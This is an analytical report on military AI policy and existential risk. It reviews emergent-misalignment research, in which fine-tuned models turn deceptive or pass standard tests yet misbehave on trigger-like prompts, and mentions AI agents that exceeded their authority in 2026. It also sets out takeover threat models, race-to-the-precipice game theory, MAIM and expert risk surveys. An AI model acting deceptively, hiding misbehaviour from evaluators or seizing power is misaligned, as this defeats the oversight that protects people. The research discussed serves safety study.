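Researchers still dispute why this happens. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to unpleasant characters. Strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked such patterns in four other models to web stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. If this account is right, military training would be most dangerous when it taught a model to act like a villain, for instance by rewarding cruelty or deceit towards its own users.

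Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the fine-tuned model adopts an evil persona. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, they measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The further the prompt, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. If so, a model that had learned something bad from military data would misbehave most in military work and least in ordinary conversation.

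It is also uncertain how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared after a model had mostly learned its task, and they avoided it by stopping training earlier, while keeping an average of 93% of the task skill. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small features of the training data, such as the length of the answers, strongly affected the results. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so a single percentage is weak evidence of whether a model has become deceptive, abusive or merely sycophantic.

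Repairing a misaligned model may only hide the problem. Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models could pass the usual tests after similar repairs and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original training. GPT-4o trained on a mix of harmless conversations and 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked to format them like code. Even training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code did not fully remove the effect. A military model could likewise look safe in a civilian test and behave differently when a prompt contained targets and coordinates.

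### What these experiments leave open about military training

The experiments mostly used insecure code, bad advice and similar material. A model that correctly identifies an enemy tank for a lawful commander is not deceiving its user or giving a wrong answer. This difference may matter a great deal, because the apparent purpose of the training seems to affect the result. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a class, the model still learned to write such code but showed no broad misalignment in their tests. However, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) shows that telling such a model "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" brought some of the misalignment back. Presenting military tasks as lawful defence might therefore prevent most, but not all, of the harm.

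Armed forces may also want models that refuse less. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) argues that military models should never refuse, because public models decline many legitimate questions from soldiers. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry that trained a model to refuse less could accidentally produce one that deceives its users. Their experiments, however, used code and medical data.

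In the closest test, Wang and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because it gave bad answers in a few narrow areas, but it showed no general malice. When they rewarded a similar version of o3-mini for wrong answers, however, it became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary o3-mini did with the same rewards. Removing refusals may therefore do little harm by itself but make later bad training more harmful.

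It is reasonable to suspect that training a model to help kill makes it generally hostile, but the evidence will remain indirect until someone publishes a direct test. Researchers could fine-tune separate copies of one model on lawful targeting tasks, unlawful targeting tasks and supply problems in the same format, then compare the copies' answers to unrelated questions with and without military wording. The hypothesis applies only to policies that involve new training, because when the Pentagon puts an unchanged commercial model on its network, using it for targeting does not alter what the model has learned.

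### Would an AI system need weapons?

A sufficiently capable misaligned system might be able to take power without controlling a military. It might steal money, break into computer networks, persuade people to work for it and eventually build its own factories and weapons. If it could take power this way, keeping it out of the military would barely slow it down. But a system that couldn't might be able to take power if a government gave it weapons, and arming it would also weaken the military, the institution most able to stop it by force.

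The disagreement is easier to follow in numbers. Let *t* be the chance that a system tries to take power over some period, and *s* the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The policy then changes the chance of a takeover by

*t*(policy) × *s*(policy) − *t*(alternative) × *s*(alternative)

The following figures are invented, with *t* fixed at 1%.

| System | *s* without military access | *s* with military access | Added chance of takeover |
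|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0% | 1% | 0.01 percentage points |
| Intermediate | 5% | 30% | 0.25 percentage points |
| Very capable | 95% | 97% | 0.02 percentage points |

Access matters most for the intermediate system, which is capable enough to use an army but would still need one. For the very capable system, a change in *t* would matter much more than access. If military training, or weaker safety work caused by competition, raised *t* from 1% to 1.2%, the added chance of takeover would be about 0.21 percentage points instead of 0.02. Someone who expects AI to become very capable soon therefore has more reason to worry about whether military policy makes it misaligned than about which weapons it controls.

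Weapons could let an AI system seize power years before it could do so by other means, when people have had less time to learn how to align or monitor it. But an early attempt might also fail and frighten governments into stronger controls, which would lower the later risk.

An AI system with access to an army would still face obstacles. The RAND team pointed out that it would have to keep running without human maintenance. Classified networks are often separate from the public internet, which makes it harder for military copies of a model to coordinate with civilian ones. And a system that captured one country's forces would still face other countries, some with nuclear weapons. If they fought back, the result could be a nuclear war, which an analyst should count under only one of the two pathways.

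Keeping frontier AI out of weapons would also not remove all of the danger, since a planning system can mislead the people who give the orders. In 2026 several AI agents exceeded their authority before people contained them, but none of the cases that Eurasia Review describes was an irreversible loss of control. Such incidents make unauthorised action by a military system plausible, but they don't show that it would seek power or be able to keep it. Estimates of *t* and both values of *s* therefore rest on judgement, and weapons access could contribute anything from a negligible share to the largest share of the risk from this pathway.

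## How rival states respond

When one government fields military AI faster, its rivals may rush to match it, carry on as before, or avoid a war they now expect to lose. Their response can determine whether faster fielding raises or lowers the risk. The table below uses invented figures for the chance of war between the United States and a nuclear rival over ten years. They are based on the assumptions that hurried fielding causes accidents, that a lead deters deliberate attacks, and that falling behind makes such attacks more likely.

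| | Rival fields slowly | Rival fields fast |
|---|---|---|
| United States fields slowly | 5% | 6.5% |
| United States fields fast | 4.5% | 6% |

Whatever the rival does, the United States lowers the risk by half a percentage point if it moves fast. But if the rival copies it, the real choice is between 5% and 6%, and moving fast raises the risk by a full point. Let *p* be the chance that the rival fields fast if the United States does, and *q* the chance that it fields fast even if the United States doesn't. The change in the risk of war, in percentage points, is then

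−0.5 + 1.5 × (*p* − *q*)

With these figures, fast fielding is the more dangerous policy if *p* − *q*, the amount by which it raises the chance that the rival also hurries, is more than one third. Much of the dispute over speed is about the size of this difference. People who think China is certain to race put it near zero, and people who think China is reacting to the United States put it much higher.

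### The race model

Suppose two armed forces each plan to test a new system for a year. One cuts its testing to nine months to field its system first. The other can't tell how well its rival's system works, assumes the worst and cuts its own testing to six months. Each cut makes sense to a government that takes its rival's timetable as given, but neither gains much of a lead and both end up with less reliable weapons.

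Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this argument into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but say it also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than safety levels do. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which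 none of them could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Take two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 1.5, and suppose that one has a capability of 1.2 and the other 0.9. What they choose depends on what they know:

- If neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*) = 0.75. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 25%.
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*e* × (*n* − 1) + 1), which gives 0.6 for the stronger team and 0.45 for the weaker. The stronger team wins with a 40% chance of disaster.
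- If both know both capabilities, only the gap of 0.3 matters. To overtake the leader, the weaker team must accept a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 (the gap divided by *e*), because its rival could then win only by abandoning safety altogether, which would make a disaster certain. The chance of disaster is 70%.

Those results are for one pair of capabilities. Averaged over all possible capabilities, with μ still at 1.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

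| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but not when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. For example, when the importance of capability (μ) is 4 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

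In the model, teams are safest when they don't know where they stand in the race, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. But the model assumes that teams' information is accurate. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this "missile gap" became an argument for building more American ones. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had at most 25 launchers for such missiles. Better information would have weakened the argument for a buildup.

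If the stronger team in the example insists on full safety and the weaker team knows it, the weaker team can win with any safety level below 0.7. It chooses one just under that, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%. But the stronger team loses the race, which at full enmity it considers as bad as a disaster. A government might therefore reject restraint even where restraint would make a disaster less likely. Rejecting restraint would reduce existential risk only if the rival would otherwise take more risk than it needed to win, or if the rival's victory would itself be an existential catastrophe.

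None of these percentages is an estimate for real armed forces, since nobody has measured μ or *e*. The model may understate the risk from military competition because it counts only the winner's safety, whereas a fault in either side's weapons could start a war. It may also overstate the risk because it assumes a single winner who takes everything, and armed forces that expect to compete for decades have less reason to gamble on being first.

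### What a lead might prevent

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy treats delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. The deterrence argument for this is that governments start wars when they expect to gain from them, and a rival with better intelligence, faster planning and more drones reduces the expected gain. If an American lead deterred China from invading Taiwan, it would remove one of the more likely routes to nuclear war between the two countries. That reduction in risk could easily exceed the risk added by a few more faulty systems.

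A lead in military AI can deter a rival only if the rival notices it. The rival can count ships and missiles, but much of the advantage from AI lies in secret software. The rival must also expect the lead to last without growing much. If it thinks its position will only get worse, it has a reason to fight now, and that reason is stronger if the lead threatens its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

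Another argument for speed is that a less careful or less free country might otherwise set the terms for everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct this view in *Against racing to AGI* to criticise it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The view assumes that someone can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it could dominate the world, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that at least one other country is racing or will race. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that democracies need to reach AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2026, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made a narrower version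 of the argument, calling American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (Lawder and Chiacu).

The race model partly supports this argument. When both teams know who is ahead and by how much, the leader's safety rises with its lead, so a gap of 0.9 instead of 0.3 would cut the chance of disaster from 70% to 10%. But this holds only because the leader uses its lead to improve safety. If Bessent is right that China is "probably many years behind" in chips, the United States has time for longer tests, and the case for tolerating imperfect alignment is weaker. Chris McGuire, the former State Department arms control expert, also thinks the United States is ahead, but says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*), which would leave less time for testing.

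### Whether rivals would hold back too

The United States has not held back on military AI, so there is no direct evidence of how China would respond if it did. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before their adversaries. Commanders who expect speed to win battles would want AI whatever the United States did, so *q* is probably well above zero.

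China's behaviour in the chip dispute suggests that American policy matters as well. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* say Beijing is prepared to answer further restrictions in kind. Chinese companies are also ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy, which Bessent attributes to China's effort to build its own. But China might have made that effort without the restrictions, and its willingness to retaliate over trade doesn't necessarily mean it would copy American restraint over weapons.

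When the United States has given up weapons, its rivals have sometimes done the same and sometimes cheated. Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. But when George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Gorbachev was losing control of the republics where many of the Soviet weapons were, which gave him his own reason to make the cuts. Military AI is more like biological weapons than nuclear ones in one important way, because a government can hide a laboratory or a computer program much more easily than thousands of warheads. So a rival could cheat, and it couldn't be sure that the United States was keeping its word.

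Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in a country's interest even if one ignores everyone else's. They start with the choice as supporters of racing see it, which has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

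They object that these payoffs leave out risks the winner would also face. Racing makes it more likely that misaligned AI takes over, that someone uses AGI to seize power, and that a rival starts a war to stop the project. It could also lead to a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, or to people gradually handing control of society to machines. If these dangers pushed the lone racer's payoff below 3, a country that expected its rival to hold back would do best to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think a country can influence its rival through cooperation and carefully designed deterrence.

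Governments may be unwilling to rely on a rival's restraint. In the usual game-theoretic model, a country that holds back alone does worst of all, so it would first want to be very confident that its rival would hold back too. Supporters of racing also argue that researchers need advanced models to learn how to align them, so slower development might add little safety. That argument has some force against a pause in research, but much less against longer testing before military use, because researchers could study the model in the meantime. A testing requirement is also less risky than a ban, since a government could shorten the tests if it found that its rival was pulling ahead.

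### Preventive attack

A state that fears losing the race could attack its rival's AI projects instead of trying to win. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which fear of retaliation deters two nuclear powers from attacking each other.

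Suppose one country tries to dominate the rest by building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Everyone is in danger if it loses control of the system, and its rivals' survival is threatened even if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project by secretly spoiling the model's training, hacking the data centre or, in the extreme case, bombing it. Knowing this, no country would openly bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

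MAIM doesn't require states to adopt military AI slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to bring AI carefully into command and control. They distinguish a bid for a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from weapons that give a large advantage but leave the other side's nuclear deterrent intact. Under MAIM, a secret military project to build superintelligence would justify sabotage, but a better targeting system normally would not.

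The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several places. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state practising MAIM has to act before the danger arrives, relying on intelligence about a training run, and could easily be wrong. A developer could spread its computers over many sites, hide them or copy the finished model, and bombing one data centre would then achieve little. The victim might also see an attack on its soil as the start of a larger war. Letting rivals inspect data centres would reduce mistakes, but in the race model they could also learn exactly how close the contest was.

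A rough calculation shows when leaders might attack anyway. Let *w* be the chance that the rival's project would give it complete dominance, *k* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *v* the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If the leaders consider dominance and nuclear war equally bad, an attack looks worthwhile to them when

*w* × *k* > *v*

Suppose a rival state believes that another state has a 30% chance of achieving dominance through AI, and that attacking it would have a 50% chance of preventing this and a 10% chance of causing nuclear war. An attack would then prevent dominance in 15% of cases and cause nuclear war in 10%, so the rival would attack. If it thought the chance of dominance was only 10%, an attack would prevent dominance in just 5% of cases, and the rival wouldn't attack. Boasts about winning the AI race could therefore be dangerous even if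 they were false, because they might raise a rival's estimate of the chance of dominance.

States have mostly carried out preventive attacks against countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting more people and money into a secret weapons programme. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and delayed the programme without ending it. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first bomb test in 1964 and decided against it. These cases suggest that governments are cautious when the target could draw in a nuclear power, and that attacks can delay a programme but can also make the target more determined.

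Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat preventive war as a cost of racing, while MAIM relies on fear of a similar attack to discourage racing. Both could be right, since a threat that usually deters may still lead to war when it fails. Estimates of how much a policy raises the risk should count preventive war mainly when the policy looks like a bid for dominance. The 30-day target for new models or a chatbot for staff work is unlikely to provoke a strike by itself.

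### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that this channel did not continue after the change of US president, and describes the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

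During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report). It took place during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

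At their Washington summit later that month, the two presidents formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)), which may matter more for accidents between ships and aircraft.

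An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid without orders, Washington would need to tell Beijing quickly and believably. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points to unanswered questions about what counts as an incident and who would answer the call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The channel would also depend on trust, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack could call it an accident.

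At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached an unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions. In the same interview, Bessent said both that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second, narrower version would let AI start small engagements by itself, and inadvertent escalation often begins with those. Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

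The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, and Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. This could make safety easier to achieve without revealing either side's progress, so it avoids the problem with shared knowledge in the race model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Nothing the two governments have announced requires either of them to test military AI for longer or field it more slowly, so the dialogue gives little reason yet to assume that China would match American restraint.

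## Published estimates of the risks involved

No one appears to have published an estimate of how much the January 2026 strategy, or any other named military AI policy, changes the chance of existential catastrophe. The executive summary of Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, a guide for philanthropic donors, describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" that could contribute to great-power war, nuclear war and, at worst, human extinction. It gives no probability for any of these outcomes.

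Other researchers have asked experts about related dangers, such as a nuclear war that kills millions or a disaster caused by AI. One study also asked how much a policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe. It is the closest precedent for estimating how much a policy changes existential risk.

### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe under six policies

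*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2024 survey in which 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. A catastrophe was defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, while 401 members of the public gave a median of 10%. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%.

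That summer, nearly all the same experts and superforecasters estimated how much each of six policies would change their forecast. Williams and colleagues told them to count only the policy's own effects and to ignore what its adoption might reveal about relations between the countries. Estimating a risk increment requires the same kind of causal comparison. The table shows the median answers.

| Policy | Change in risk, experts | Change in risk, superforecasters |
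|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis communications network joins all nuclear-armed states | −25% | −15% |
| All nuclear-armed states carry out failsafe reviews | −20% | −10% |
| Five nuclear powers agree on how to assess AI in NC3 and stop using high-risk AI there | −20% | −7% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests | −10% | −5% |
| The US president can no longer order a nuclear launch alone | −10% | −3% |
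| Seven nuclear-armed states sign a treaty to stop making material for weapons | −9% | −3% |
| All six policies together | −50% | −42% |

In a failsafe review, a government looks for ways its systems could cause an accidental or mistaken launch and plans fixes. Participants who expected little from these reviews argued that accidents are only a small part of nuclear risk compared with deliberate use. If they are right, false alarms and machine errors contribute less to total nuclear risk than AI's effect on leaders' decisions to start or escalate a war.

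The AI policy is a moratorium on high-risk models that would cover the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. About 78% of the experts and 86% of the superforecasters thought it would lower the risk, and the rest expected no effect. Nobody thought it would raise the risk, even though AI could also help officers recognise a false alarm. One likely reason is that governments could keep the safer uses.

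These answers describe the effect of adding a safeguard, but they can also give the effect of going without one. If the policy lowers the risk from 5% to 4%, then failing to adopt it raises the risk from 4% to 5%, a relative increase of 25%. In general, if a safeguard lowers the risk by a share *d*, going without it raises the risk by

*r* = 1 / (1 − *d*) − 1

The superforecasters' 7% reduction becomes an increase of about 7.5%. Both results are slightly too low, because the original forecasts already allowed for some chance that governments would adopt the policy. (The experts' median for adoption was 20%, the highest of the six, and the superforecasters' was 9%.)

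Neither figure estimates the effect of Hegseth's strategy. The strategy mostly speeds up AI outside nuclear systems and directs one country's forces, whereas the moratorium would bind five countries. The forecasts also do not separate the effect of the moratorium from that of the agreement on how to assess AI. The participants answered before the United States used a language model to help find targets in a war.

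Multiplying the medians is also risky. A 20% reduction from 5% is one percentage point, but when Williams and colleagues calculated each expert's reduction in percentage points, the median was only 0.5. For the superforecasters, the product of the medians was 0.07 points and the median reduction was 0.04. This can happen if, for example, three experts forecast risks of 1%, 5% and 20% and expect the policy to cut them by 50%, 20% and 0% respectively. The median forecast is 5% and the median cut is 20%, which multiply to one percentage point, but the experts' reductions are 0.5, 1 and 0 points, with a median of 0.5.

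The effects of several policies don't simply add up either. The experts' estimated reductions for the six policies sum to 94%, but they expected only a 50% reduction from all six together. The policies overlap, since a failsafe review and a crisis network could both stop the same false alarm from leading to war. The superforecasters' reductions sum to 43%, almost exactly their estimate for the whole package, though this may be a coincidence.

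### What other events would do to the nuclear forecasts

The spring survey also asked how the forecasts would change if certain events happened before 2030. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 25% and thought it would make a nuclear catastrophe 2.3 times as likely. If both figures are right, eliminating the chance of an invasion would lower the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 43%, and reducing it from 25% to 20% would lower the risk by about 9%.

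This gives a rough sense of how much the deterrence argument for speed matters. By the experts' estimates, an American lead in AI that cut the chance of an invasion by five percentage points would do less than half as much good as the AI policy in the table, while a lead that cut it by 15 points would do more good than the policy. But only 36 experts estimated how much an invasion would raise the risk, and their answers could reflect what an invasion would reveal about China's intentions as well as what it would cause. Deterring an invasion may therefore do less good than this calculation suggests.

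The median participant would not have changed their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. This is weak evidence against giving much weight to AI that finds submarines, because many participants expected an effect but disagreed about its direction. The median expert and the median superforecaster would each have tripled their forecast after a mistaken nuclear launch, though the experts put the chance of such a launch before 2030 at only 1.3% and the superforecasters at 0.1%.

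### The risk that practitioners expect and the risk they accept

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, carried out between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. About 87% worked or had worked for the US government, which makes them the group closest to the people who write military AI policy. The sample is not representative, because the researchers recruited through professional contacts and recommendations. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, supported the survey.

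The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. But only 26% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI will kill more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many therefore seem to expect that people would survive a loss of control, or to count milder cases, such as one runaway program, as operating outside human control.

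Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About 35% of respondents said less than 1%, 26% said 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

Only 56 people gave a definite answer about both the risk they expected and the risk they would accept. Of these, 45% expected a risk above their own limit, 39% expected one below it, and 16% chose the same range for both. The researchers claim in a chart heading that most experts put the risk above their limit, but 45% is not a majority. Their figure of 61% "at or above" the limit includes the people who chose the same range, but someone who picked 1% to 5% both times might expect a risk of 1% and accept one of 4%. The comparison also covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't show whether respondents consider military AI too dangerous.

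Hegseth's strategy puts speed ahead of safety. Among the practitioners, 38% wanted a balance between the two, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% leaned towards speed. Most (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7% expected it to reduce that risk.

Forty-two respondents answered an optional section on nuclear weapons. Half thought the risks of putting current or near-term AI into NC3 outweighed the benefits, 21% viewed it positively, and 29% were neutral or had mixed views. When respondents ranked the dangers, 62% put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and 62% put automation bias under time pressure in theirs. These answers suggest that *r* is more likely to be positive than negative for AI in NC3, but they don't measure its size.

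### Forecasts of disasters caused by AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress until 2030 is slow and AI remains only a capable assistant, their median estimate was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, it was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

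The fivefold difference in risk is between two rates of technical progress, not two policies. It applies to a military policy only to the extent that the policy changes how likely rapid progress is. Suppose, using invented figures, that military spending on AI raised the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 52%. If the forecasts are right and the faster progress itself causes the extra risk, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 6% to 6.16%. The policy could also raise the risk in other ways that these forecasts do not measure, for example by leading developers to test their models less.

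The panel considered military systems only in connection with much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Participants most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure to cause it, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no separate probability for the military cases. A single air strike could pass the 50-death threshold. The strike on the Iranian school killed three times as many people, though former officials blamed human error.

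The highest published figure that mentions weapons comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 AI experts anonymously judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, and could change their answers after reading each other's reasons. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), assuming that governments and organisations kept their existing practices and added no new protections against AI risks. With practical protections in place, the estimate fell but stayed above 10%.

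The 21% covers criminals who write malware and terrorists who design pathogens, as well as armies with autonomous weapons, so it is not an estimate of the risk from military AI alone. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions such as democracy. A cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would qualify. The 21% is also a mean, which a few very high answers can raise. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the mean is 14% but the median is 5%.

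The Delphi panel also gave a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race to deploy AI and release unsafe systems. This risk resembles the pathway through rival states, but the estimate again includes commercial competition.

### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI developers sincerely believe their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, publicly agreed that staff believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of extinction risk.

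Similar estimates already existed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hinton had estimated the risk at 10% to 20% and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated about a 10% chance over a century of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, which includes outcomes that people survive.

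Emil Michael rejected the warning on behalf of the Pentagon at a defence industry conference in Washington. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that he described Coxon's message as a collection of familiar fears in "one well-written tweet". He argued that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the possible harms. He did not give a probability in that account.

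Both sides had interests at stake, though these don't show who is right about the risk. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some people dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing that made the company's products sound powerful. But Coxon had left two months before he would have received his shares. Michael was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and said the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company.

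Other forecasters have given much lower estimates than Hubinger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so those participants might give higher figures today. Hubinger knows more than most forecasters about current models, but he may not be better at predicting how societies will respond to them. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

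Hubinger's figure covers AI as a whole, so even if it is right, it is not an argument against any particular military policy. Michael may be right to reject the 10%, but he could still be wrong about his own department, because a policy that added just 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction would be extremely dangerous.

### Why the figures cannot be added or compared

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
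|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 (Williams and colleagues) | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | By 2045 | None | Median 5% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 (same study) | Same | By 2045 | None | Median 1% |
| 111 US practitioners, 2026 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | None | Median 33% |
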